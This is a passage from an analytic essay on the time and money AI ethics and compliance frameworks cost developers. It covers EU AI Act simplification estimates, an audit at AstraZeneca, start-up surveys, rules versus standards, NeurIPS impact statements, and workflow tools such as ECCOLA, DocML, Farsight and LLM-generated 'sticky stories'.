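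These are all forecasts, since the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey with 15 respondents, is one of the few reports of hours actually spent. Seven of them (47%) reported spending less than 10 hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That would be under 120 hours a year, far below the 880 in the example. But most of the organisations were still in the early stages of preparing for the AI Act, so the figure may mostly reflect how little they had done.

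### What the Digital Omnibus might save

An estimate of what companies save when a law is made lighter should show where its burden lies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), estimated the savings at about €297 million to €433 million. It became law in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The staff document gives yearly amounts for each change.

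| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Delay the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready | €68–204 million |
| Move some supervision from national authorities to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documentation for small mid-caps, the size above small and medium-sized companies | €2.5 million |
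| End registration for systems exempted from the high-risk category | €0.15 million |

The largest saving rests mostly on an assumed cost per company. Commission staff multiplied €1,000 in training costs by the roughly 222,750 EU companies that have at least ten employees and use AI. They had asked companies about these costs, but 36% of respondents chose the range from zero to €10,000, which is too wide to establish the average. Large companies were over-represented among the respondents, so the staff guessed that the average would be considerably lower. Most of the companies in the calculation use AI but don't develop it, so the saving is a poor measure of the burden on developers. The proposal also moved the duty to promote AI training to the Commission and national governments, and the table omits what they will spend on it.

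The estimate of the saving from delay also comes from a survey. Without agreed technical standards, companies would have to work out for themselves what the law requires, and the Commission estimated that this would raise their costs by 34% on average. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure, and the 34% average seems to treat them as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives an average of about 57% and a saving of roughly €113 million to €340 million, so the Commission may have underestimated the saving.

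Only the measures in the last two rows of the table reduce what developers have to write down or register, and together they make up less than 1% of the total. The proposal would also have let many more small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management, previously open only to the very smallest. Commission staff estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit but did not put a monetary value on the change, and they wrote that they had no reliable evidence on the cost of the measures missing from the table. Quality management was the largest set-up cost in the CEPS study, so the table may omit the change that matters most to a growing start-up.

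A much bigger figure, projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, often appears in the same debate. It covers the EU's whole digital package, which also changes the rules on cookies, data protection and reporting cyberattacks (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). The German AI Association (2026) cited the figure as a sign of "the genuine scale of the problem" and described the burden on start-ups and smaller companies as disproportionate.

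### Hours counted at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi provide a rare count of hours from inside a company. For 12 months they followed AstraZeneca, a drug maker with about 76,000 employees, as it prepared for and went through an outside audit against its own ethics principles. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

The audit lasted 14 weeks in late 2021 and took around 2,000 person-hours. The auditors used interviews and documents to examine the company's overall arrangements and a selection of AI projects. One interviewee, surprised that the questions were about assumptions and complete documentation, said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The auditors did not test any models or review code or datasets, so an audit that included technical tests would have taken longer.

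Most of the work came before the audit. AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its principles and another year to introduce them across the business, and people in some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived. About four people worked full-time on this during 2020 and 2021. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about 13,600 hours, nearly seven times as many as the audit took. This excludes the time of the senior managers and developers they consulted.

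AstraZeneca was large enough to handle the audit, which took less than two minutes per employee when averaged across its whole workforce. The same audit would take a ten-person start-up more than a tenth of its working year.

AstraZeneca also had trouble deciding what counted as an AI system, the N in the formula. One manager insisted that "We are not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company eventually gave up on a strict definition and listed examples. The framework excluded a routine statistical test but covered an automated test that helped assign patients to different groups in a clinical trial. Without a complete inventory, nobody could have calculated the cost per system, and the auditors relied on business units to suggest projects for closer review.

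Mökander and Floridi believe that companies have good reason to pay for audits, because problems are cheaper to fix when they are caught early. They cite an estimate that a software bug found in testing can cost up to 15 times as much to repair as one found during design. If the same is true of ethics problems, the formula overstates the net cost of a framework, because it doesn't subtract the cost of the repairs avoided. But the estimate concerns ordinary software bugs, and an audit that tests no models will miss many faults. The researchers did not measure whether the audit changed any of AstraZeneca's systems, and they disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

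Model cards and impact assessments are the forms developers meet most often, but published measurements of how long teams take to complete them are scarce at best. The Commission's estimates are a rough substitute. It estimated that documentation and providing information for a high-risk system would cost about €8,000, or 200 hours at €40 an hour. It expected registering a system in the EU database to take no more than 2.5 hours, including the time to understand the requirements. Without timings from real teams, nobody can say whether an estimate of half an hour per requirement is too high or too low.

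### What start-ups give up

Start-ups give up more than time when they follow ethics principles. For *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) asked AI start-ups whether they had a set of ethics principles and what they had given up to follow them. They contacted 3,790 firms between January and March 2021, and 225 (6%) responded. Of the respondents, 58% had principles.

That percentage, like the others on ethics, covers 160 firms, of which 93 had principles. Because of those principles, 37 of the 93 (about 40%) had turned down business, 33 (about 35%) had stopped using certain training data and 10 (about 11%) had dismissed an employee. The paper gives lower figures, 23% for refused business and 21% for dropped data, because they are shares of all 160 firms.

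More than half of the 93 firms had acted on their principles in at least one of these costly ways, a better record than the accounts of symbolic compliance in larger organisations would suggest. The rest had not, although some may never have faced a conflict.

The survey measured how often start-ups lost something by following their principles, but not how much they lost. A firm that deleted a small, redundant dataset counts the same as one that lost the data its product depended on. Respondents also judged for themselves whether their principles caused the loss, and a founder may prefer to remember a failed deal as a matter of conscience. Founders who care about ethics were probably more likely to reply. Bessen and colleagues adjusted for differences in age and location between firms that replied and firms that didn't, but they could not adjust for how much founders cared about ethics.

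Outside help seems to make a difference. Start-ups that shared data with a technology firm were about 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business and 15 points more likely to have dropped data. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology firms pass on their norms or prefer partners who have principles. In the formula's terms, a start-up might be borrowing part of its set-up from a larger company. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

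Start-ups with experience of the GDPR were also more likely to have principles, and 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data, perhaps because they had procedures they could reuse. However, Bessen and colleagues counted a firm as experienced if, among other things, it had deleted data to comply with the GDPR. Some firms may therefore have reported the same deletion twice, once as GDPR compliance and once as a result of their principles.

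Start-ups may recover part of the cost later. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports an updated survey with 376 responses, in which start-ups that had dropped data, turned down business or hired minority programmers tended to receive more venture capital afterwards. Merely having an ethics policy was not associated with more funding. Investors may reward costly actions because these are harder to fake than a policy. Another possible explanation is that start-ups promising enough to attract money anyway can better afford to refuse a customer.

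### Pressure from investors and customers

Investors and clients often determine whether a young company has the money for extra work. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups. Most valued careful methods, but many of their investors and clients couldn't assess such methods or had no interest in them. Two recalled presenting the scientific merits of their products to investors, who dismissed them as "science projects" or "high school projects".

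Some investors and clients had fixed ideas of what a good result looked like. One entrepreneur said the accuracy figure had to be at least 90%, whatever it measured. If the correct answer was among the model's first three guesses less than 90% of the time, the company could count the first five guesses instead, without changing the model.

This pressure can make a fairness requirement a commercial disadvantage. One founder deliberately included varied data so that the product would work for more people, and found that it looked worse than competing products that used more uniform data. Suppose two companies have equally good models, which are right on 95% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones. A company that tests only on easy cases can advertise 95% accuracy, while one that tests on an equal mix has to report 90%. The second company may lose a sale for being more honest, and an estimate of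 compliance hours would not include that loss.

Deadlines cause similar problems. AI products need specialised staff, labelled data and continuous monitoring, and one entrepreneur pointed out that investors used to ordinary software may set deadlines too short for sound methods. Several start-ups avoided venture capital for reasons like this, and some used crowdfunding.

Most of the entrepreneurs approved of privacy law, and some considered it a competitive advantage. However, of those who discussed getting AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), all but one found the process legally or financially arduous, and some looked for loopholes or grey areas in the rules. Partly because approval was expensive and difficult, one company moved from AI products that its founder believed could save lives to a more profitable product that she considered less useful.

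One entrepreneur objected to the high cost of getting FDA clearance rather than to the standard itself, and thought the FDA asked for relatively little data. The entrepreneur also said customers were "much more receptive to the FDA stamp than they are to stats". A start-up that can afford approval may be able to use it to persuade customers who can't judge the evidence for themselves.

Winecoff and Watkins don't claim that their small sample represents start-ups in general, but their interviews show that founders have some choice. One said the company had refused client requests it felt uncomfortable with, and was looking for investors who would accept losing some sales for the same reason. Another acknowledged that their company's ability to decline money was "a luxury".

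## Does more detail make a framework easier or harder to follow?

Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed call guidance too abstract to use, yet developers also complain that frameworks demand too much. These complaints seem to conflict, because making guidance less abstract usually makes it longer. ACM and IEEE-CS warn in the preamble to their *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* that details without aspirations can become "legalistic and tedious", while aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty".

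A framework can be both too long and too vague. A long framework has many requirements, and a vague one makes each requirement take longer because every team has to work out what it means. ALTAI, the EU's checklist, is long and leaves fairness undefined, so a conscientious team has to work through many requirements and also decide what fairness means.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is what lawyers call a standard, and "drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses the choice in economic terms. A rule usually takes more effort to create, because somebody has to work out the right speed in advance. A standard tends to take more effort to apply, because each driver has to work it out on the road, and a judge may have to do so again afterwards.

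The argument reduces to a short formula. A detailed rule is worth writing when

D < n × (a_s − a_r)

D is the extra cost of drafting the rule, n is the number of times people apply it, and a_s and a_r are the costs of applying the standard and the rule once.

Suppose a company tells its teams to "make sure the model is fair". Each team spends 12 hours reading about fairness, arguing about which groups matter and choosing a test. A specialist could instead spend 150 hours writing a rule that names the groups, the test and the acceptable gap, and a team could then work out what to do in two hours. The rule saves ten hours per team, so it pays for itself once 15 teams have used it. A firm with 40 systems would save 400 hours for its 150 hours of drafting. A start-up with one system would spend 150 hours to save ten. (These hours cover only the work of interpretation. Running the test takes the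 same time either way.)

The start-up does much better if somebody else writes the rule. A standards body could spend almost 10,000 hours drafting one for 1,000 companies with one system each, and that would still take less time in total than having every company interpret the principle alone. The European Commission expected a lack of technical standards for high-risk AI to raise companies' costs for the same reason.

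However, this calculation assumes that a team with a vague requirement will interpret it. Suppose 30 of the firm's 40 teams just write "no fairness concerns" and only ten spend the 12 hours. The vague version then takes the firm 120 hours. The rule takes 230 hours, 150 for drafting and two for each team, so it now looks more burdensome, although four times as many teams know what to test. Kaplow made the related point that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. Some resistance to detailed requirements may come from teams that put no work into vague ones.

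*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a command distinguishes between cases from when those distinctions are made. A legislature can make them before people act, or a court can make them later, so a standard can become quite detailed after judges have applied it to enough cases. Ethics frameworks are often worded like legal standards but have no judges. If nobody decides whether a particular launch was "fair", the next team has no precedent to follow, and a company that made a vague public pledge can decide later what it meant.

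### Where detailed rules go wrong

Some rules don't fit the system they're applied to. Some ALTAI questions, for example, were irrelevant to the pedestrian detector SMIRK. If the fairness rule doesn't suit five of the firm's 40 teams, and each of those five spends 20 hours on a pointless test or on arguing for an exemption, the firm loses 100 of the 250 hours it had saved. The specialist can write exceptions into the rule, but each exception takes time to draft and gives every team more to read.

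A rule can also go out of date before it has saved as much time as was spent on it. A rule that compares error rates across groups works for a model that approves or refuses loans, but not for a chatbot that writes a different letter to each applicant, because the chatbot has no single error rate to compare. If the firm switches to chatbots after ten teams have used the rule, it will have spent 150 hours on the rule and saved 100.

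Numerical limits create another problem, because teams may aim at the number instead of its purpose. A team that has to keep the gap between groups below three points can improve the model or choose easier test pictures until the gap is 2.9. Vague standards don't prevent evasion either, since a team can argue that almost anything it did was reasonable.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a written code changes decisions. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They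 told the rest that the backbone was ACM's code of ethics, and showed them a brief version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations, most adapted from developers' posts on an online forum or from an earlier study of business ethics.

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

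The experiment is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the margin of error on a difference between the groups can be as much as 19 percentage points. The participants also had no job or bonus at stake and reported only what they would do. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, although others found no effect.

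Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the result to argue that guidelines alone can't govern AI developers and that regulation is necessary. They may be right, but the experiment didn't test regulation or any other penalty. The control group also had a guideline, the sentence about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared one general sentence with a longer set of general duties. The extra text had no detectable effect. An instruction written for one of the 11 situations might have had one, but McNamara and colleagues didn't test that.

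The researchers did find one hint that a closely matching example might work better. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = 0.013). This evidence is weak because the researchers did not choose who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. Still, the 19 students knew what had happened to a company that made the same choice, which they could not have learned from the code of ethics.

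### Precise numbers from fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits are more precise than codes of ethics because they turn "fairness" into numbers. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners as they assessed whether a model could predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty already knew one of two free toolkits, Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then used it on a similar task.

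The toolkits helped the ten newcomers. They did not readily think about fairness in the first task, but in the second they discussed how their models' outputs could be unfair, weighed different measures against accuracy and thought about remedies. Yet 12 of the 30 practitioners took the toolkits at face value: six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. They ran every measure in the toolkit and declared the model satisfactory when some measures reached a threshold, which they had often picked arbitrarily.

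A toolkit makes a fairness measure easy to calculate but leaves the user to choose the measure, which is harder. Conversation seems to have helped more with that choice. Participants began to think about what the measures meant when the interviewers asked about specific uses, and one credited the discussion more than the toolkit. Those who had learned about fairness from researchers or in interdisciplinary teams all judged their choices by the specific case. But people who seek out researchers or such teams may be more critical to begin with, and the interviews can't separate that from the effect of working with them. Adding more text to the toolkit seems unlikely to help much, since Fairlearn already contained warnings and Balayn and colleagues found that practitioners didn't always seem to consider them.

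### From free-form statements to a checklist at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tried both a loose requirement and a more structured one. In 2020 it required every paper to include a section on the work's broader impact, positive and negative. It gave little guidance, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the section was not applicable.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words, but statements ranged from two words ("Not applicable") to 4,337, in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model. About 10% of papers opted out. The rate ranged from 1% for papers on social aspects of machine learning to 25% for papers on theory, so three-quarters of the theory papers included some attempt at a statement even though opting out was allowed. Some authors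 investigated ethical problems thoroughly, but overall, words for benefits were more common than words for harms. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors had an incentive to play harms down.

NeurIPS also had something close to a judge, a group of ethics advisers who considered papers that reviewers had flagged and that had strong technical reviews. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. Of those two conditions, only removing a dataset changes the research itself.

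The following year's organisers reported that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. They made the impact statement optional and introduced a checklist with a question about negative impacts, examples of harms and suggestions for thinking about who might suffer them. They also allowed the conference to reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found impact statements in 768 of the papers from 2021, or 32.9%. Their median length in the main text was 113 words. The statement had become optional that year, so the drop from 90% should not be attributed to the checklist.

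The guidelines asked authors for ways to reduce any harms they identified. In a random sample of 231 statements, 11% proposed one and 2.2% had carried one out. More than a third discussed positive impacts, although the instructions concentrated on negative ones. Some attributed possible harm to malicious users (14%) or to people who would apply the method in the wrong setting (18%). These may well be the real dangers, but the authors could not control them, and more detailed instructions for describing harm would not have changed that.

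Ethics review also grew, from 13 papers to about 265 in 2021, though the figures are only loosely comparable because the way papers were selected had changed. Organisers checked that authors had followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations only when a paper's acceptance depended on doing so.

The wording has since changed. In 2023, the broader impacts question began with "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", according to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica Hullman, 2024). Under the newer instructions that appear in *FormCoach* (2025), NeurIPS rejects any paper without the checklist before review, and authors must answer each question "Yes", "No" or "NA", with a justification of one or two sentences.

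Strictness about form has not produced consistent answers. Three recent papers on general methods give different answers to the question of whether they discuss both positive and negative impacts. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) answers "Yes", then states that its authors foresee no negative impacts. *ModHiFi* (2025) answers "No" because the work is foundational and not tied to an application. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) answers "N/A" for much the same reason. Three papers are too few to generalize from, and every answer may be honest. But a tally of the answers would show one paper that discussed its impacts, one that didn't and one that was exempt, even though all three teams held roughly the same view of their work.

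ICML, another large machine-learning conference, requires an impact statement, but its template, as it appears in *Tool-Genesis* (2026), offers a stock statement that there are many potential consequences but none the authors need to highlight. Authors whose work has only well-established kinds of impact may copy it word for word. This takes almost no effort and gives readers almost no information, much like the two reworded sentences that one researcher in Baldwin and colleagues' survey admitted to using. The template does give authors a reason to be careful, since the statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper for ethics review.

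In 2024 NeurIPS tested an AI assistant that commented on authors' checklist answers. It generally gave four to six specific points on each of 15 questions, or 60 to 90 points per paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that this helped some authors improve their papers, although the study could not establish that the assistant caused the changes in submissions. Of 52 respondents, 20 complained that the assistant was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so inaccuracy may be less of a problem, but 90 comments would still take a long time to read.

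### Detail for decisions and detail for reports

It seems useful to distinguish decision detail from reporting detail. Decision detail guides a team's choices by specifying what to measure, who decides, and which result stops or changes the work. Reporting detail only adds to what the team has to write down. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a different answer would change what anybody does next. The advisers' demand to remove a dataset passes this test, but the "Yes" or "N/A" on a checklist usually doesn't. None of these studies compared the two kinds directly, so the distinction is an inference from several partial results.

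Detailed reporting is sometimes useful. A supplier's report could have helped the Norwegian marketplace decide whether to use its recommender system, for which it had no bias analysis. Such a report should contain what the buyer needs to decide, which may be a table of error rates rather than a general discussion of fairness.

One requirement for SMIRK, written in three ways, shows the difference. Suppose a new version of the model misses 12% of wheelchair users and 7% of other pedestrians, but the team has not measured either rate yet.

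| Version | Requirement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "The system must treat all pedestrians fairly." | The team may never discover the gap |
| Reporting detail | "Describe in at least 500 words the groups affected, the possible sources of bias and the measures taken." | The team may write a good description and release the model |
| Decision detail | "Before each release, the test lead compares the miss rate on at least 3,500 pictures of wheelchair users with the rate for other pedestrians. If it is more than three points higher, the safety manager delays the release or restricts where the system operates." | The test reveals a five-point gap, and the safety manager has to act |

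The number of pictures matters as much as the threshold. The team could not tell from the 200 pictures of wheelchair users in the earlier example whether the true gap exceeds three points, but it can with 3,500.

Labelling those pictures takes about 29 hours at half a minute each, but the team can reuse them. If it releases a new version every two weeks and the test takes an hour to run, labelling and testing come to 55 hours in the first year. A six-hour report for each release would add up to 156 hours. The longest of the three requirements therefore also takes less time to follow than the report, as long as the team can find or generate the pictures in less than about 100 hours. For a team that releases once a year, the report takes much less time.

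The detailed version still has the weaknesses of any rule. It doesn't cover children, and it makes no sense for a vehicle that only operates where there are no pedestrians. A team could also pass by using only pictures taken in bright daylight. Restoring the one-line principle as a statement of purpose would help, as would allowing the safety manager to approve a different test and record the reason. A test lead who knows the purpose is to protect all pedestrians has grounds to reject a set of pictures with no night scenes, even though the rule doesn't mention them.

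## Which changes to tools and workflow have been shown to help?

A well-written requirement doesn't help if nobody on the team remembers it. SMIRK's test lead has to think of wheelchair users in the busy week before a release, find the right pictures and know where to record the result. Researchers have tried to make this easier with better checklists, cards for planning meetings, prompts inside programming software and stories about what could go wrong.

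A tool can improve the assessments people write without leading them to change the product. Most researchers who tested these tools measured what people wrote or said in a session of an hour or two, and very few looked at the product afterwards.

### Questions that fit the team's work

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) were concerned that practitioners would misuse a fairness checklist that ignored their needs, so they designed one with 48 practitioners over several rounds (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*). Other practitioners later rewrote this checklist for their own products.

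The *AI Fairness Checklist* usefully advises teams to consider people who belong to several groups at once. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of older men, older women, younger men and younger women among its applicants, and it approves half of each sex and half of each age group. It could still be approving 80% of older men and 20% of older women, with the pattern reversed among younger people. A team that checks sex and age separately would miss this. Checking combinations takes more data, though, because the team needs enough cases in each one. Two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations.

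Designing a checklist with practitioners is a good way to find out what they think they could use, but it can't establish that they will use the checklist or that doing so will make their systems fairer. Deng and colleagues see progress because practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work in 2020, whereas those in the 2024 study fitted the items into their existing routines. But the 2024 participants had volunteered for a study about doing that. According to *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), practitioners may misuse or ignore tools that don't suit their workflow and their employer's incentives. Co-design can improve the fit with the workflow, but it won't change incentives such as a bonus that depends on the launch date.

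Another approach is to spread the questions out over the course of a project. *ECCOLA* (2020) describes a deck of 21 cards in eight themes, such as data, transparency and fairness, that a team can use alongside its existing development method. Many software teams work in sprints, short periods for which they agree in advance what to build. In *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021), the team picks the relevant cards for each sprint and writes down why it chose them. At the end of the sprint, it reviews the actions it had planned and picks cards for the next one.

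A team that is preparing training data can therefore take the card on data quality and leave most of the others for later, which is much less daunting than facing 69 questions at once. But because the team chooses the cards, a data scientist who sees no ethical concerns in a project could leave out the fairness card every time, although a manager could at least check the written reasons. The cards also provide questions without answers, on the grounds that correct answers are rare in ethics, so the team still has to set its own thresholds.

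Teams can also turn the cards into user stories, which are short statements of who needs something and why. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) describes how a project on smart passenger terminals did this, starting from workshop notes. For SMIRK, a story might read, "As a wheelchair user, I want the car to detect me as reliably as it detects people on foot, so that I can cross the road safely." The team can put this in the same list as its other work, estimate how long it will take and assign it to someone. It can also require the miss-rate test to pass before the work counts as finished, because without a test the story only restates the one-line principle.

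The evidence for ECCOLA is thin. *A Deployment Model* cites an initial validation in which developers and product managers paid more attention to ethics, even when nobody enforced the use of ECCOLA's cards. That is encouraging, since most teams have nobody to enforce it. But *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) acknowledged that nobody had analysed the method beyond its development and validation, and paying more attention to ethics does not necessarily change the product.

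A company that faces several frameworks can save time by combining them into one form. If three frameworks ask 30 questions each, and 20 of the questions are the same in all three, a combined form needs 50 answers instead of 90. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, designed such a form for the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with help from 14 practitioners and six compliance experts. It has sections on the system's use, its risks, the measures against them, its benefits and who is responsible for it.

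The practitioners had trouble picturing realistic risks under the headings that the official documents use, such as risks to individuals, groups and societies. In response, the researchers regrouped the risks on the form by source: the technical components, people's interaction with the system, and its wider effects on society. An engineer can usually say something about the components, which gives the team a place to start.

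To test the template, Bogucka and colleagues asked two people who had worked on a meeting app to respond to 32 prompts, and arranged the responses into a report. Eight other practitioners from the same company and five compliance experts then compared it with a report in a more typical layout. They rated the new one as more complete and broader in scope. The two reports had largely the same content, except that only the new one listed benefits, so the layout probably affected the ratings. Bogucka and colleagues also cite experiments by Johnson and Heidari in which a template's design affected how students playing company roles perceived risks and responsibility.

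However, the 13 people who gave the ratings were reading a finished report. Their opinions are useful to a company that wants readable reports, but they don't show how long the form takes to fill in or whether filling it in helps a team notice problems it would otherwise miss.

### Prompts inside the software

A separate form is easy to put off until the model is finished. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) examined the documentation of 132 models. Only 35% included any discussion of bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% described a process for dealing with ethical problems. The researchers examined 50 model descriptions, called "model cards", from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only one discussed ethics or bias.

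They then built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which many data scientists write code alongside their results and notes. A panel next to the notebook lists the sections of a model card, including one on ethical considerations. Each section comes with a short description and links to good examples. If data scientists export the card with sections still empty, a message encourages them to go back. The panel also links the card to the relevant code, so they can update both together.

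To test DocML, the researchers gave 16 people an incomplete model card and two tasks of about 20 minutes each. Eight of them, chosen at random, had the DocML add-on. Three of those eight wrote something about ethics, such as that the model used race and ethnicity, and none of the other eight did. The result is promising but could easily be luck. If exactly three of the 16 would have written about ethics with or without the add-on, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be assigned to the DocML group.

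DocML did not help people correct mistakes. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies between the card and the notebook. The group with DocML fixed nine of a possible 24, and the other group fixed ten. DocML did make it easier to find the code that a section described, and most of its users kept the notebook and card consistent when they added new text.

The experiment may well understate the effect of a reminder, because the researchers had told both groups about model cards beforehand and nobody had the chance to forget them. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study this effect. But people who notice a message in a one-hour study may click it away unread after six months.

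Farsight intervenes earlier, while somebody is writing a prompt, the instructions that make a general language model do a particular job. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built it into a tool for writing prompts. Next to the prompt, the user sees news reports about related AI failures, as well as possible uses of the product and people it could harm. A language model generates the uses and harms, which the user can edit, delete or add to in a branching diagram. For example, one suggestion for a prompt that detects toxic text was that a personnel department might use it to screen job applicants, which many participants had not thought of.

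The researchers tested Farsight with 42 people at Google. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then assessed the toxic-text detector using either Farsight, a simpler version without the diagram, or a document that combined two existing guides. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than in their first attempt, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. Those who had used the document listed almost the same number as before.

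The last task is the most convincing part of the study, because the participants had to think of the harms themselves. People listed about four more harms with the tools than with the document, but a language model had written many of those and the participants had only selected them. After using Farsight, people thought more about who would use a product and how, having previously focused on technical failures. The diagram doesn't seem to explain the gain in the number of harms, since people who worked without it improved just as much.

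A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. Wang and colleagues had seven raters score the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them, and found no significant difference between the tools. But the raters hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, for example, three raters put the likelihood at 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. With so little agreement, the comparison could have missed a real improvement or a real decline.

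Farsight also discouraged some participants because it gave them problems without solutions. One warned that "People have an empathy quota" and that the tool might use it up. Developers might learn to ignore warnings about harm, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms when most of them require no action. The researchers later added links to safety resources. A reminder that developers can act on, such as a test to run before the next release, would probably stay useful longer than another list of dangers.

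### Stories about the team's own system

The prompts in DocML and Farsight can only help people who are willing to read them. Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach practitioners who aren't, such as the data scientists they had watched skip the fairness sections of their templates. They thought these people had grown tired of the usual news stories about biased hiring and policing.

Their remedy was "sticky stories", a term taken from a business book about memorable ideas. One of their examples is about lift maintenance, which no one on the team would have thought of as a fairness problem. A company uses AI to schedule lift repairs, and the system keeps postponing maintenance on the accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it except one employee who depends on it. The lift eventually breaks down with him inside during the shareholder meeting, and an investigation finds the same neglect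 in dozens of buildings.

A language model writes the stories in several steps. The practitioner describes the system, its purpose and a typical use. The software combines types of harm with people who could suffer them, including people a developer might overlook, and generates a story for each combination. It then prompts the model for less predictable versions, discards repetitive ones, adds concrete detail and keeps the two most severe stories. In the researchers' tests, this took about 50 seconds, compared with nine for ordinary stories from a single prompt.

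In an automated rating of 240 stories, 78% of the sticky ones counted as surprising, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones. All the sticky stories were concrete, compared with hardly any of the ordinary ones. Fewer of the sticky stories were relevant (89%, compared with 98%) because some were too dramatic to be believable. Both kinds were about the practitioner's own type of system, so relevance can't explain any advantage the sticky stories have.

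It is difficult to find reluctant people for an experiment on ethics, so the researchers advertised the study as being about evaluating machine learning in general. They posted on LinkedIn, Twitter and a Slack community, and received 291 responses. They screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI and those who seemed fraudulent or careless. They had usable results from 29 practitioners, who each received a $35 gift card.

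Each participant completed two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment template for a project of their own, one on access to resources and opportunities and one on stereotyping and demeaning content. The researchers randomized the order of the sections. Participants completed whichever section came first without any stories. For the other section, the researchers randomly gave each person either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones.

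| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Increase in time | 0.8 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

On the second task, people with sticky stories spent twice as long as people with ordinary stories. Nahar and colleagues say in their introduction that the sticky-story group spent ten times more time on identifying harms, but a ratio of ten or more appears only in the increases over the first task, which were 11.2 minutes for that group and 0.8 for the other. Their claim of about five times as many new categories is closer to the table (4.5 times), but the difference is roughly one category per person.

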